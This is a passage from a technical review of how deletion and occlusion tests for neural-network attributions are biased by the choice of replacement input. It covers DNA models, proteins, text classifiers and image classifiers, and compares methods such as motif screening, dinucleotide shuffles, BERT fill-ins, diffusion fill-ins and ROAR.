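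The two explanations overlap because some motifs, such as CACGTG and the GC box, contain CG and so are more common in random DNA than in most of the genome. Counting motifs in high-scoring random sequences would not, alone, distinguish between the explanations.

A better test would vary motif presence and CG frequency separately. A researcher could generate four groups of artificial sequences, with and without matches to the protein's motif, and with CG pairs either as rare as in the negatives or as common as in uniform random DNA. If the score stays high in CG-rich sequences that contain no motif, composition is enough to explain it. If it is high only when a motif is present, chance motifs are the better explanation. If it is high in all four groups, that would suggest the model responds to something else about artificial DNA.

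Shuffling real sequences can also help, depending on what the shuffle preserves. Civale, Bagdanov and Magi (2026), in *What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition*, rearranged sequences while keeping the count of every six-letter word. This controls strictly for composition, but it also keeps every copy of CACGTG, so it cannot separate composition from short motifs. A shuffle that keeps only the counts of letter pairs preserves the CG pairs and breaks up most of the motifs.

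Their results do suggest that many DNA tasks depend heavily on composition in this broad sense. On 57 datasets, they compared classifiers that used only counts of six-letter words with classifiers that used the internal representations of DNA models without fine-tuning. The word counts did better than DNABERT-2 on 44 datasets and HyenaDNA on 40, but better than NTv3 on only 13.

Civale and colleagues then tested the same classifiers on shuffled sequences. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, performance fell by an average of 0.143 for NTv3, 0.063 for HyenaDNA and 0.024 for DNABERT-2. The classifiers built on DNABERT-2 therefore made little use of word order. Fine-tuned models like those in the deletion tests might use order more, but Civale and colleagues make no claim about them.

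Changing the training data would address the cause of the problem. One task in *DART-Eval*, a benchmark for DNA language models, uses negatives made by shuffling real regulatory sequences while preserving the frequencies of letter pairs. A model trained on such data cannot tell the classes apart by counting CG pairs, because both have the same number. It also learns to classify DNA with the right composition but the wrong order as negative, so it should be less likely to mistake random replacements for a binding site.

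Han and Kim draw a related conclusion about attributions. If composition alone is enough for a task, the model does not need to use the motif, and a faithful attribution will not highlight it. The fault then lies in the task, not in the attribution method or the network.

### What to report, and how far the reanalysis goes

Han and Kim end with four things that a study of this kind should report:

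- the prediction for a fully masked input, before any deletion curve
- for every measure of overlap with known motifs, the level expected by chance and the corrected value
- whether a classifier could do the task without using the order of the letters
- the unit of replacement (letters or tokens), whenever a study compares models with different tokenizers

None of these checks needs a laboratory experiment. The first requires one run of the model, and the last requires writing one sentence. But the first would have caught only the CTCF failure. For MAX, N passes that check easily but random letters fail, so a study that uses random letters as the replacement should instead report the score for fully random sequences, averaged over many draws.

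The second item comes from another part of the audit. Zhou and colleagues also took the stretch of DNA with the highest total attribution, made it as long as the known motif, and measured how much of the motif it covered. A stretch placed at random covers part of the motif by luck. For a motif of L letters in a sequence of W letters, the expected share is

L/(W − L + 1)

With 512 letters, this is 6/507 = 0.012 for a six-letter motif and 21/492 = 0.043 for one of 21 letters. Across 268 proteins, Han and Kim found chance levels between 0.0118 and 0.0427. They then corrected the scores for chance and repeated the fine-tuning several times:

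| Protein | Runs | Mean corrected overlap | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | 5 | 0.568 | 0.503 to 0.678 |
| GATA1 | 5 | 0.409 | 0.271 to 0.491 |
| MAX | 3 | 0.293 | 0.276 to 0.326 |
| SP1 | 3 | −0.009 | −0.022 to 0.001 |
| TBP | 3 | −0.011 | −0.022 to 0.006 |

GATA1, which the audit treated as a failure of resolution, scores higher than MAX, one of the audit's easy cases. This ordering is not stable across runs. The first three GATA1 runs gave 0.48 to 0.49, but the next two gave 0.316 and 0.271, no better than MAX. The models' ability to separate bound from unbound sequences hardly changed between runs, so two models can evidently predict equally well and still produce quite different attributions. The gap between CTCF and the two proteins near zero is much more reliable.

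The study has other limits, most of which Han and Kim acknowledge. Some of the corrected values depend on numbers they read off a published plot. The detailed analysis covers five proteins and two model architectures, and the result for 268 proteins concerns only chance levels, not model behavior. For SP1, the test set had just 65 sequences with a known binding site. They kept N as the masking symbol to match the audit, and note that using the padding token instead changes the deletion curve. They did not try blocking attention to the removed letters or averaging over many possible replacements, either of which might eliminate the CTCF problem.

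## How genomics avoids creating new binding sites

When biologists destroy a binding site in real DNA, the letters that replace it may form a new site. Researchers who run deletion tests face the same problem. A DNA molecule cannot contain an N, so biologists have developed rules for choosing among the four real letters. Most of these rules also work on a model's input.

### Screening the substitute

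One rule is to generate a substitute, scan the edited sequence for known motifs, and start again if a new motif appears. Qi, Jung and colleagues (2022), in *Large‐scale analysis of Drosophila core promoter function using synthetic promoters*, applied this rule to fruit fly core promoters, the 150 or so letters around the point where transcription starts. They designed 3,826 sequences and measured the activity of about 3,000 of them in fly cells.

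They made two versions of each single-motif knockout. One filled the gap with a random sequence in which every motif on their list scored below its threshold. The other used the sequence at the same position in CG15674, a natural promoter with no known motif. They then scanned each finished design for binding sites that the change had accidentally created or broken.

Scanning the finished design matters because many accidental motifs span a junction between new and old letters. A ten-letter substitute overlaps 16 seven-letter stretches, but only four of them lie entirely inside it. A scan of the substitute alone would miss the other 12.

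Screening also ensures that the test compares the original sequence with DNA that has no binding site. If a researcher rejects every random window that contains CANNTG, the imaginary CANNTG classifier's average output falls from 0.62 to 0. Finding each acceptable window takes two or three draws on average.

A scan finds only catalogued motifs. When Qi and colleagues inserted ideal copies of known motifs into promoters that had none, some insertions lowered the activity, perhaps because they disrupted the sites of unknown proteins. The letters around the motifs also mattered, since moving the motifs of one promoter, RpL5, into the surroundings of others cut activity more than tenfold on average.

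Even the fixed substitute may affect promoter activity. The motifs of the promoter CG8157 were more than twice as active when surrounded by the sequence of CG15674 as in their own. That experiment replaced all the surrounding sequence, so it doesn't show that any short piece of CG15674 distorted a knockout result. Comparing the random and fixed substitutes could reveal such distortions, but the main results don't separate the two substitutes.

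Strengthening a motif instead of removing it is another way to catch a faulty substitute. Knocking out a motif called TTGTTrev more than doubled the activity of two promoters, which could mean that the substitutes had created activating sites. But when Qi and colleagues replaced natural copies of TTGTTrev with its ideal version in three promoters, the activity fell. The motif's core also matches the binding site of a known fly repressor, so the increase probably came from losing the motif.

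The catalogue may be even less complete when sequences are tested on a neural network instead of a cell. In *Machine-guided design of cell-type-targeting cis-regulatory elements*, Gosai, Castro and colleagues (2024) trained a network called Malinois to predict how strongly a 200-letter sequence activates a gene in three types of human cell. They extracted 36 distinct motifs from the network's attributions, and 31 of these clearly matched a known human binding motif. A screen based on standard catalogues could therefore miss the other five.

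A researcher could add the model's own motifs to the list, but they come from attributions, which the deletion test is supposed to check. Keeping only replacements that the model scores low would be worse, because it would make the drop in output look larger whatever the attribution.

### The least compatible letter

If the motif is known, the replacement letters don't have to be random. In *The regulatory control of Cebpa enhancers and silencers*, Repele, Krueger and colleagues (2019) studied the DNA that controls *Cebpa*, a mouse gene involved in making white blood cells. To destroy a binding site, they changed each letter to the one that occurs least often at that position of the motif.

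Suppose a protein's sites have these letter frequencies, which are invented for illustration:

| Letter | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| G | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| T | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.88 | 0.05 |

The rule turns GATA into CCGC, so CTGATACC becomes CTCCGCCC. The last seven letters now differ by only one from CCCGCCC, which is the GC box on the opposite strand, so removing the GATA site has nearly created a new binding site.

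Repele and colleagues guarded against this by running each edited sequence through a model of how proteins bind DNA and regulate the gene. They confirmed that the target site was gone, no new site had appeared and the other sites were intact. If an edit failed any of these checks, they used the second-rarest letter at a few positions. In the example, putting T in the last position gives CTCCGTCC, which is two letters away from the GC box.

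The check covered the 15 proteins in their model, a small fraction of those that bind mouse DNA. Sundaram and colleagues also used unfavourable letters, and they compared their edited sequences with a motif database. They made at most four changes per motif, and changing fewer letters leaves fewer chances to create a site by accident.

This method suits a laboratory that wants to be sure a site no longer works. It works poorly for a deletion test, because an incompatible letter adds evidence against binding as well as removing evidence for it. In the earlier additive example, the method would replace A with T, as complementing did, and so produce the largest possible drop. A full deletion curve also has to replace positions outside known motifs, and the method doesn't specify letters for those.

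### Averaging over random segments

Gosai and colleagues averaged over accidental motifs instead of screening for them. They took sequences that contained a given motif, replaced every copy of it with random letters and ran Malinois on the result. They did this five times with different letters, averaged the five predictions and subtracted the prediction for the original sequence.

If one of the five substitutes contains an activating motif, averaging reduces the motif's effect to a fifth. Averaging also works for motifs that nobody has catalogued, which is its main advantage over screening. But it only dilutes accidental motifs, so common ones such as CANNTG still shift the result. Screening each substitute against a catalogue and then averaging the accepted ones would combine the two protections.

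Five draws are plenty for an average over thousands of sequences but few for the deletion curve of a single sequence. In the additive example, the drop at one position would have a standard deviation of 0.7 with five draws, which is large compared with a removal effect of 2.

Gosai and colleagues also ran something close to a deletion test. They used attribution scores to mark stretches of sequence that raised or lowered the predicted activity, and randomised one kind or the other. Randomising the positive stretches abolished activity in the cell type they had designed the sequence for, while randomising the negative ones raised the predictions.

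For comparison, they randomised positions outside both kinds of stretch. They limited how many, because randomising most of a sequence introduces too much noise, and tried to match the number replaced inside the stretches. Matching helps separate the effect of losing important letters from the effect of adding random ones. They could not always match the number, because some designed sequences had too few unimportant positions left.

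### Shuffling letters and pairs

Uniform random letters change the sequence's composition. Shuffling the existing letters instead keeps the count of each letter, and a dinucleotide shuffle also keeps the count of each pair of adjacent letters.

The dinucleotide shuffle treats a sequence as a walk. Each letter type is a place, and each neighbouring pair is a one-way path between two places. CTGATACC uses the paths CT, TG, GA, AT, TA, AC and CC once each. The shuffle finds another walk that starts and ends at the same letters and uses exactly the same paths. There are only four such walks:

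- CTGATACC, the original
- CTATGACC
- CCTGATAC
- CCTATGAC

Two of the four possible shuffled sequences contain GATA, so the shuffle would leave the motif somewhere in the sequence half the time if all four were equally likely. Shuffling GATA alone cannot remove the motif, because no other four-letter sequence has the same first and last letters and the same adjacent pairs.

Shuffling the GC box, GGGCGGG, has the same weakness even when the shuffle doesn't have to preserve adjacent pairs. The sequence has only seven distinct orderings, one for each position of the C, so a plain shuffle returns the original one time in seven. A shuffle that preserves pairs can't put the C at either end, which leaves five orderings and raises the chance to one in five.

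Shuffling can also recreate the box one or two positions from its original place. For example, GGGGCGG does not contain a complete GC box, but it forms one with the next letter if that letter is a G. When the letters on both sides are random, a dinucleotide shuffle leaves an intact box about a third of the time, and a plain shuffle about a quarter. Replacing the box with seven uniform random letters would almost never restore it.

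Shuffling a wider window lets a motif's letters move further apart. *Tangermeme* (Schreiber, 2026) includes this operation in a toolkit for analysing DNA models. In one demonstration, Schreiber inserted the ten-letter motif ATGATGTCAT into 100 random sequences, applied a dinucleotide shuffle to a 45-letter window around it, and compared the predictions before and after. In natural DNA, however, a window that wide may contain other motifs, and any drop in the prediction would then partly reflect their loss.

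*Interpreting cis-regulatory interactions from large-scale deep neural networks* (2024) introduces CREME, a toolkit that uses shuffles on a larger scale. It perturbs the input of Enformer, a network that predicts gene expression from very long stretches of DNA, to find the elements that enhance or silence a gene and how they interact. Shuffling a long element almost never recreates it but is likely to create new short motifs, so averaging over several shuffles is still worthwhile.

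Shuffling is awkward for a deletion curve that replaces letters one at a time. A single letter has only one ordering, so the first step would change nothing. Later, if the selected letters are scattered, shuffling them preserves the letter counts but not the neighbouring pairs. The method works better when each step replaces a window of several dozen letters.

### Inserting a motif instead of destroying it

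The reverse test, global importance analysis, inserts a motif into many backgrounds and averages the change. Koo and Ploenzke (2019), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks Beyond Attribution Methods*, write the importance of a motif placed at position i as

Importance = E[f(x) with the motif at position i] − E[f(x)]

where E is an average over background sequences.

The design of the comparison partly determines how well the effects of chance motifs in the backgrounds cancel. Gosai and colleagues compared 5,000 random sequences containing the motif with 5,000 separately generated ones without it. If both groups vary equally, the standard error of the difference is about 2% of the standard deviation among random sequences. Schreiber instead used the same 100 backgrounds before and after insertion, so each chance motif appears on both sides of the comparison unless the insertion overwrites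 it.

Whether subtraction removes the effect of a chance motif in the background also depends on how the model combines motifs. Koo and Ploenzke describe ResidualBind, a network that predicts where proteins bind RNA. For the protein RBFOX1, inserting more copies of UGCAUG showed that the network adds up their effects, so subtraction exactly cancels the effect of a chance copy. In BPNet, a network for DNA-binding proteins, a second Nanog motif nearby strengthens the effect of the first, so a chance copy changes the effect of the inserted one and subtraction cannot remove that change.

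Long backgrounds often contain copies of a motif by chance. Schreiber inserted CACGTG, the motif of the protein MYC, into 100 random sequences of 2,114 letters to test methods that locate important stretches in an attribution. He counted only the inserted copy as correct. Each background should contain about 0.5 further copies by chance, or roughly 50 across all 100, and a method that found one of these would be marked wrong even though the motif was there. Schreiber acknowledges the problem and argues that it affects all the methods he compares.

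The backgrounds should also resemble the model's training data. Koo and Ploenzke suggest sampling letters according to their frequency at each position, shuffling real sequences with or without preserving the frequencies of adjacent letter pairs, or inserting the motif into real sequences from the negative class. They warn that synthetic backgrounds can mislead if they lack structure that real sequences have. For example, the protein VTS1 preferentially binds GCUGG in the loop of an RNA hairpin. Random RNA often has no suitable hairpin around the inserted motif, so the motif's average effect across random backgrounds would understate its effect in a hairpin loop.

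Insertion answers a different question from deletion. It estimates what a motif does on average across many backgrounds, while a deletion test measures how much one prediction depends on the letters in one real sequence. Two imaginary models show how far the answers can diverge. Each responds to two motifs, and the real sequence contains both. Ignoring chance copies, the output changes as follows:

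| Model's rule | Drop after deleting one motif | Rise after inserting one motif into random DNA |
|---|---|---|
| Either motif is enough | 0 | 1 |
| Both motifs are necessary | 1 | 0 |

In living cells, binding sites can be redundant or depend on one another. Repele and colleagues found that the proteins GATA and Myb act redundantly to silence *Cebpa*, so destroying only one protein's sites would miss its contribution. In mouse DNA that came from ancient viruses, Sundaram and colleagues found that three motifs worked together, and destroying any one reduced activity about as much as destroying all three.

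In the fly promoters, the TATA box was tested by both removal and insertion. Knocking it out greatly reduced the activity of CG8157, but inserting an ideal TATA box into promoters without known motifs did not raise their activity. Inserting the motif INR2 raised it about a hundredfold.

Gosai and colleagues tested 36 motifs with Malinois, both by inserting each motif into random DNA and by replacing it with random letters. In both tests, all 36 had effects in the direction that their attribution scores predicted. This agreement makes it unlikely that accidental motifs produced the main results. It does not validate the attribution for any particular sequence, because both results are averages.

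### Learned masks and protein sequences

A researcher can also train a second network to select which letters to randomise. Linder and colleagues (2022) did this with Scramblers, in *Interpreting neural networks for biological sequences by learning stochastic masks*. A Scrambler gives each position a probability for every possible letter. Nearly all the probability stays on the original letter at important positions, while the probabilities at unimportant positions approach a background distribution. The method draws letters from these probabilities and runs the original model on the resulting sequences.

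One version of the Scrambler learns to randomise as much as possible while keeping the prediction the same. Another learns to change the prediction by randomising as little as possible. The model always receives real letters. Training uses many draws, so a rare accidental motif has little influence.

A motif that random letters often create could still mislead the Scrambler version trained to change the prediction, because training rewards any change. If random letters at some position often complete a motif that counts against the predicted class, this version may mark the position as important even though its original letter contributed nothing. The version trained to preserve the prediction would tend to keep the original letter there to avoid that change. In both cases the mask partly reflects what the random letters add.

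Scramblers also work on proteins, where random amino acids are an alternative to alanine, which laboratories often use. Alanine has a small side chain, so substituting it for another amino acid removes most of the original side chain's contacts without adding much bulk or any charge.

The two substitutes can bias the test in opposite directions. Alanine favours helices, a common structural element of proteins, so replacing part of a helix with alanines may leave its shape intact and understate the importance of the original amino acids. Random replacements can include proline, which tends to break helices. If all 20 amino acids are equally likely, a random stretch of ten contains at least one proline about 40% of the time. A model that predicts structure could give a lower score because of the proline, even if the original amino acids were unimportant.

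Alanine can also create a new site. Cells attach sugars to many proteins at an asparagine followed by any amino acid except proline, and then by serine or threonine. In the sequence asparagine–proline–serine, the proline prevents this. Replacing the proline with alanine completes the pattern, so a model that has learned to recognise these sites would respond to one that the original protein lacked.

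## Predicted fill-ins and models trained with missing inputs

Screening and shuffling rely on properties of DNA, but two other remedies work on any kind of input. Researchers have developed them mainly on text and photographs. One fills each gap with content that another model predicts from the surroundings. The other trains the classifier on inputs with gaps, so that the occluded inputs in the test resemble its training data.

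### Averaging over predicted words

Two papers from 2020 fill gaps in text with BERT, which can give a probability to every word that might stand at a hidden position. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, average the classifier's output over these words. Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, do nearly the same and call their method OLM. Both estimate the output without the word at position i as

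m(i) = Σ p(w | rest) × f(rest with w at position i)

The sum is over BERT's vocabulary, and p(w | rest) is the probability BERT assigns to word w given only the rest of the sentence. This is m(S) from the earlier formula for a single position, with BERT's predictions determining which words are plausible there.

Kim and colleagues illustrate the idea with the sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun", which their classifier rates as positive with probability 0.979. Replacing the second comma with PAD lowers this to 0.890. A comma carries no opinion about a film, so the drop is probably a substitution effect. BERT's suggestions for the same position include "a", which leaves the output at 0.977, and "not", which lowers it to 0.457. But BERT gives "not" a probability of 0.002, so that replacement adds only 0.001 to the average drop.

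The full sum over replacement words needs more than 30,000 runs of the classifier for each position. Kim and colleagues skip words with a probability below 1 in 100,000, which leaves 791 runs on average and hardly changes the scores. Harbecke and Alt draw 100 words per position instead.

When several words are missing, Kim and colleagues fill the gaps one after another, so that each prediction depends on the earlier ones. If two neighbouring gaps are equally likely to hold "New York" or "Los Angeles", filling them separately would produce "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time. The letters of a motif depend on each other in the same way.

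Attributions also depend on the quality of the predictor. Kim and colleagues tried giving every word the same probability, the counterpart of uniform random letters, and judged the resulting attributions inaccurate. In one example, fine-tuning BERT on film reviews lowered the score of "film" from 0.256 to 0.007 and that of "movie" from 0.631 to 0.321. The lower scores may reflect an improvement, since neither word expresses an opinion. However, a predictor trained on many film reviews will also restore "film" more often, which would lower the word's score even if the classifier relied on it.

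### Comparisons with PAD, UNK and deletion

Kim and colleagues compared three attribution methods on 700 sentences from film reviews. Each method scored words by how much the classifier's output changed when a word was replaced. One used PAD as the replacement, one used UNK, and the third, input marginalization, used BERT's predictions. The deletion test then replaced up to 20% of the tokens, most important first, with words drawn from BERT. They stopped at 20% because BERT's predictions get worse when too much of a sentence is missing. The area under the curve, where lower is better, was 0.528 for PAD, 0.517 for UNK and 0.497 for input marginalization.

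Harbecke and Alt ran no deletion test. They measured how closely OLM's scores correlate with those from cutting out a word or replacing it with UNK:

| Classifier's task | Correlation with cutting out | Correlation with UNK |
|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Is a film review positive or negative? | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Is a sentence grammatical? | 0.25 | 0.21 |

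The low figures for grammar make sense because deleting almost any word can make a sentence ungrammatical, which is what this classifier detects, while BERT tends to supply a word that fits. The correlations show that the choice of replacement matters a great deal, but not which replacement is right.

One of their examples is the negative review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending". "Forced" received a high importance score only from the two methods based on BERT's fill-ins. When BERT replaced it with "cold" or "old", the classifier stayed certain that the review was negative, but "warm" or "beautiful" made it almost certain that the review was positive. The score for "forced" therefore comes largely from a contrast with compliments. Deleting the word adds no compliment and leaves a review that is still negative.

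### When the predictor restores the word

A good predictor may put back the very word that the test removed. Let p be the probability that it gives to the original word, and let a be the classifier's average output over all the other candidates. Then m(i) = p × f(x) + (1 − p) × a, so

f(x) − m(i) = (1 − p) × [f(x) − a]

For a uniform random letter, p is 1/4, so those draws gave three quarters of the drop from draws that excluded the original. BERT's p can be much closer to 1. In the "hot air balloons" example from *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021), BERT assigns "hot" a probability of 0.9997. The drop for "hot" can then be at most 0.0003, even if the classifier uses only that word.

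On three datasets, BERT's first choice of fill-in was the original word 49%, 59% and 65% of the time, and the share was highest where the texts were longest. BERT gave these correct guesses an average probability of 0.81 to 0.86. Pham and colleagues conclude that a typical correctly guessed word cannot get an attribution above about 0.19.

That limit applies to differences in probability, which OLM uses. Input marginalization subtracts log-odds, where the limit is looser. If the classifier is 99% sure and p is 0.81, the output can fall to 0.80, a drop of 4.6 in base-2 log-odds. If p is 0.9997, the largest possible drop is only 0.04. The objection is therefore strong for words BERT is almost certain of, but for the average correct guess it is weaker than the figure of 0.19 suggests.

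Pham and colleagues also replaced the classifier's last layer with random weights, which should change any attribution that depends on the classifier. On film reviews, 62% of the input-marginalization scores changed sign, compared with 71% of the scores from deleting words. The scores for "hot" and "air" stayed near zero every time.

As with mask tokens, a score near zero is correct if "absent" means replaced by something that fits the context, but it misleads someone who wants to know whether the classifier uses the word. The problem gets worse when several words can be predicted from each other. "Hot", "air" and "balloons" can each score near zero even if the prediction depends on the phrase. Removing all three together would reveal that dependence.

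Leaving the original word out of the average doesn't solve the problem. The most likely replacement BERT predicts for "hot" is "compressed", with a probability of about 0.0001, so the average would be taken over words that hardly ever occur in that position.

A predictor for DNA could do the same to a motif. Suppose it uses the remaining ATA in GATA to give the missing G a probability of 0.9. The earlier GATA detector's output then falls by only 0.1, compared with 1 if the replacement is N. This penalises an attribution that ranks one letter from each of several motifs first, as random draws do, but more strongly.

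### The replacement in the test favours its own attribution

Pham and colleagues reproduced the result in favour of input marginalization. They then added an attribution that Kim and colleagues had left out, based on simply cutting out each word, and a deletion test that also cuts words out. The table shows the area under the curve, where lower is better:

| Data | Words in the deletion test | Input marginalization | PAD | UNK | Cutting out |
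|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Cut out | 0.473 | 0.437 | 0.446 | 0.424 |
| Film reviews | Replaced by BERT | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.505 | 0.507 |
| Sentence pairs | Cut out | 0.391 | 0.280 | 0.374 | 0.251 |
| Sentence pairs | Replaced by BERT | 0.282 | 0.324 | 0.364 | 0.333 |

On both datasets, input marginalization ranks first when BERT supplies the replacements and last when the test cuts words out. RoBERTa's predictions gave the same pattern on the film reviews. This happens because each attribution measures how much the output falls after one kind of replacement, and the first step of the deletion test then makes the same kind of replacement. Kim and colleagues' result therefore shows that the attribution and the test agree, but it is not evidence that either is faithful.

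Realistic fill-ins may also matter little when only one word is missing. Deleting one word lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 1.1 to 4.9 percentage points, and replacing it with BERT's prediction lowered it by 0.2 to 4.9. Removing about half the words lowered it by 16 to 26 points. Fill-ins can therefore help more in a deletion curve that runs beyond the first few words than in a one-word attribution, but BERT also has less context to predict from.

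### Predicted and random words in ReAGent

*ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) uses predicted words to explain text generators. It repeatedly replaces a random 30% of the prompt with RoBERTa's predictions and measures how much less likely the model's original next word becomes. If the probability falls, the replaced tokens gain importance and the others lose it. The process stops once the original next word stays among the model's top three predictions when the least important tokens are replaced.

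Soft perturbation, which Zhao and Aletras proposed in 2023, evaluates importance scores by setting some of the numbers in each word's vector to zero instead of removing whole words. If a word has an importance of s, the removal version of the test zeroes each number with probability s, and the retention version keeps each number with probability s. For a word with a score of 0.8 and a vector of 1,000 numbers, about 200 numbers remain in the removal test and about 800 in the retention test.

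For text generators, Zhao and Shan score the removal test as

H(original, partly zeroed) / H(original, fully zeroed)

H is the Hellinger distance between the model's predictions for the next word. It is 0 when the predictions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common.

Soft perturbation uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order, and it doesn't require choosing how many words to remove. But a partly zeroed vector doesn't belong to any real word, so the input is still unfamiliar to the model. The test also depends on how the scores are scaled. If they add up to 1 over a prompt of 36 tokens, the removal test zeroes about one in 36 vector entries, however the scores are distributed. This gives concentrated scores an advantage, because putting the whole score on one token removes that token, while spreading it evenly leaves every token with 97% of its vector and may hardly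 change the model's output.

Zhao and Shan tried replacing RoBERTa's predictions inside ReAGent with random words, and with random words of the same part of speech as the original. The table averages their results over six models from the GPT and OPT families. Scores are logarithms relative to a random attribution, and higher is better.

| Replacement | Steps before stopping | Removal score | Retention score |
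|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted by RoBERTa | 247 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| Random word | 4,082 | 6.9 | 1.3 |
| Random word, same part of speech | 2,283 | 3.1 | 1.3 |

They prefer predicted words, which need far fewer steps, and say that the alternatives bring no consistent gain in faithfulness. That is true of the retention score, but random words had the highest removal score on all six models. This may be because a random word rarely restores what was there, or because the runs with random words were about 17 times as long, which gave the scores more time to improve. Either way, the experiment shows that realistic replacements reduce the number of steps an attribution needs, but it doesn't support the idea that they make the attribution more faithful.

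### Fill-ins that try to change the answer

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh use fill-ins for the deletion test itself. They train a second language model, the editor, to fill gaps in a text so that it fits a given label. The test hides the 10% of tokens that an attribution ranks highest, and the editor fills the gaps to fit the classifier's second-ranked label. If the classifier's prediction doesn't change, the test hides 20%, and so on up to 50%. A better attribution should change the prediction with fewer tokens replaced.

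For the instruction-following version of Gemma, 1% to 11% of the edited film reviews were out-of-distribution, compared with at least 20% for the four ordinary removal methods.

With the smallest of three editors and the version of Gemma fine-tuned on film reviews, the test had to hide an average of 33.5% of the tokens when a gradient-based attribution chose them and 44.6% when they were chosen at random. On news articles, the figures were 42.9% and 44.0%, so the test barely distinguished this attribution from chance.

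The three editors gave similar rankings of the attributions. For the instruction-following model, the rankings from any two editors had an average correlation of 0.74 to 0.76, while the correlation between an editor and an ordinary method of removal was 0.48 to 0.57. This makes the results less likely to depend on which editor is used. But all three were trained on the same task in a similar way, so they may share biases.

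The main difficulty is that the editor deliberately adds evidence for another answer. In "The film is good", changing "is" to "isn't" reverses the meaning, so an attribution that ranks "is" first would score very well, even if the word contributed nothing to the original prediction. The test measures how easily editing the chosen words could change the answer. This is a contrast, like replacing a DNA letter with its complement, and its effect may be quite different from that of losing evidence. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also warn that the editor might exploit the same shortcuts as the classifier.

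### Filling photographs with a diffusion model

*Faithfulness Under the Distribution* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) fills the gaps in photographs with a diffusion model, a network that turns noise into a realistic image in many small steps. Its method, FUD, keeps the pixels that an attribution ranks highest, puts noise everywhere else and uses the diffusion model to complete the picture. After every step, it resets the kept pixels to their original values. If the attribution is good, the classifier should stay confident, so a higher score is better.

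A diffusion model that sees a cat's ears will probably draw the rest of the cat. To prevent this, FUD also pushes the image away from the predicted class. Leaving out the rule that fixes the kept pixels, the direction of each change is

∇ log P(image) − ∇ log P(class | image)

The first term comes from the diffusion model and makes the image more realistic. The second comes from the classifier under test, and subtracting it makes the class less likely. FUD uses the second term only in the last 5% of the steps, because the classifier's response to an image that is still mostly noise means little.

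The second term reduces one bias by adding another. FUD chooses the new pixels to lower the classifier's confidence, so they are no longer a sample of what might plausibly be there. In the earlier formula, this is a deliberate substitution effect. The second term may also lower confidence through tiny changes that fool the classifier without removing anything visible. Zhu and colleagues give such adversarial effects as a reason for not testing images that keep only the unimportant pixels.

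They evaluated FUD on 1,000 photographs, with eleven attribution methods and two classifiers. An automatic detector tried to tell the altered images from real ones. On its scale, 1 is perfect detection and 0.5 is guessing:

| Source of altered images | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary insertion and deletion | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| FUD | 0.69 | 0.65 |

FUD's images are clearly more similar to the classifiers' training data, but the detector still does better than chance. FUD takes a few seconds of computing per image at each step of the curve, while filling with zeros is almost instantaneous.

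The curves were also smoother. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a curve that falls at every step, rose for all eleven attribution methods on both classifiers, including from 0.22 to 0.69 for integrated gradients on ResNet-50. A smooth curve is easier to read but isn't necessarily more faithful. The comparison is also hard to interpret, because the method removes unimportant pixels, while the discussion of smoothness describes removing important ones. If the two tests ran in opposite orders, the order could explain part of the difference.

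Zhu and colleagues count the resemblance of FUD's images to the originals as a further advantage. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, FUD averaged 0.75 and ordinary deletion 0.27. With half the pixels masked according to integrated gradients, FUD reached 0.95. But a high score may mean that the diffusion model has restored what the test removed. Suppose an attribution wrongly ranks part of a cat's face as unimportant. If the missing pixels are scattered, the diffusion model can rebuild the face from their neighbours, and the test won't detect the mistake.

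### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues took a different approach in 2019 with ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute an attribution for every training and test example.
2. Remove a fixed share of the most important positions from each example.
3. Train a new classifier on the altered training examples.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test examples.

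The new classifier's inputs had gaps throughout training, so a loss of accuracy should come from missing information. Deleting the inputs that a better attribution ranks highest should lower accuracy more.

Pham and colleagues applied ROAR to film reviews, training five classifiers for each setting. The table gives the classifiers' average accuracy in percent after deleting the highest-scoring words. Average accuracy was 92.6% with no words deleted.

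| Attribution | 10% removed | 20% removed | 30% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 89.2 | 87.8 | 85.6 |
| Cutting out one word at a time | 74.6 | 68.9 | 67.9 |
| Input marginalization | 76.2 | 70.1 | 66.5 |
| LIME | 75.5 | 75.3 | 77.5 |
| LIME with BERT fill-ins | 74.0 | 72.2 | 70.8 |

All the attributions did far better than chance. Input marginalization was no better than cutting out one word at a time. Pham and colleagues compared the two at three levels of removal, using both plain ROAR and a version that replaces words using BERT. Only one of the six differences was statistically significant, and it favoured cutting words out. If the comparisons were independent, chance alone would produce at least one such result about a quarter of the time, so this is only weak evidence that input marginalization is worse.

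BERT's fill-ins did seem to help LIME, which normally removes about half the words at once. This fits the finding that removing many words does much more damage than removing one. But in the row for plain LIME, accuracy oddly rises between 20% and 30% of words removed, although the classifier has fewer words to work with.

One possible explanation is that the choice of which words to remove reveals the review's class. LIME gives its highest scores to words that support the predicted class, so removing them leaves the negative words in a positive review and the positive words in a negative one. A new classifier could learn this reversed pattern and use negative words to identify positive reviews. If so, part of the apparent benefit of the fill-ins comes from a fault in the test.

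The pattern of gaps can also leak the class. Suppose every sequence that a protein binds contains a six-letter motif, and an attribution identifies it perfectly. Replacing the top six letters with N's leaves a solid block of N's in each bound sequence but scattered N's in the unbound sequences, which have no motif. The new classifier can learn that a block of N's means "bound" and remain accurate without any letter of the motif. ROAR would then give a poor score to a perfect attribution, and could give a better score to a less precise one that left a less distinctive pattern of gaps.

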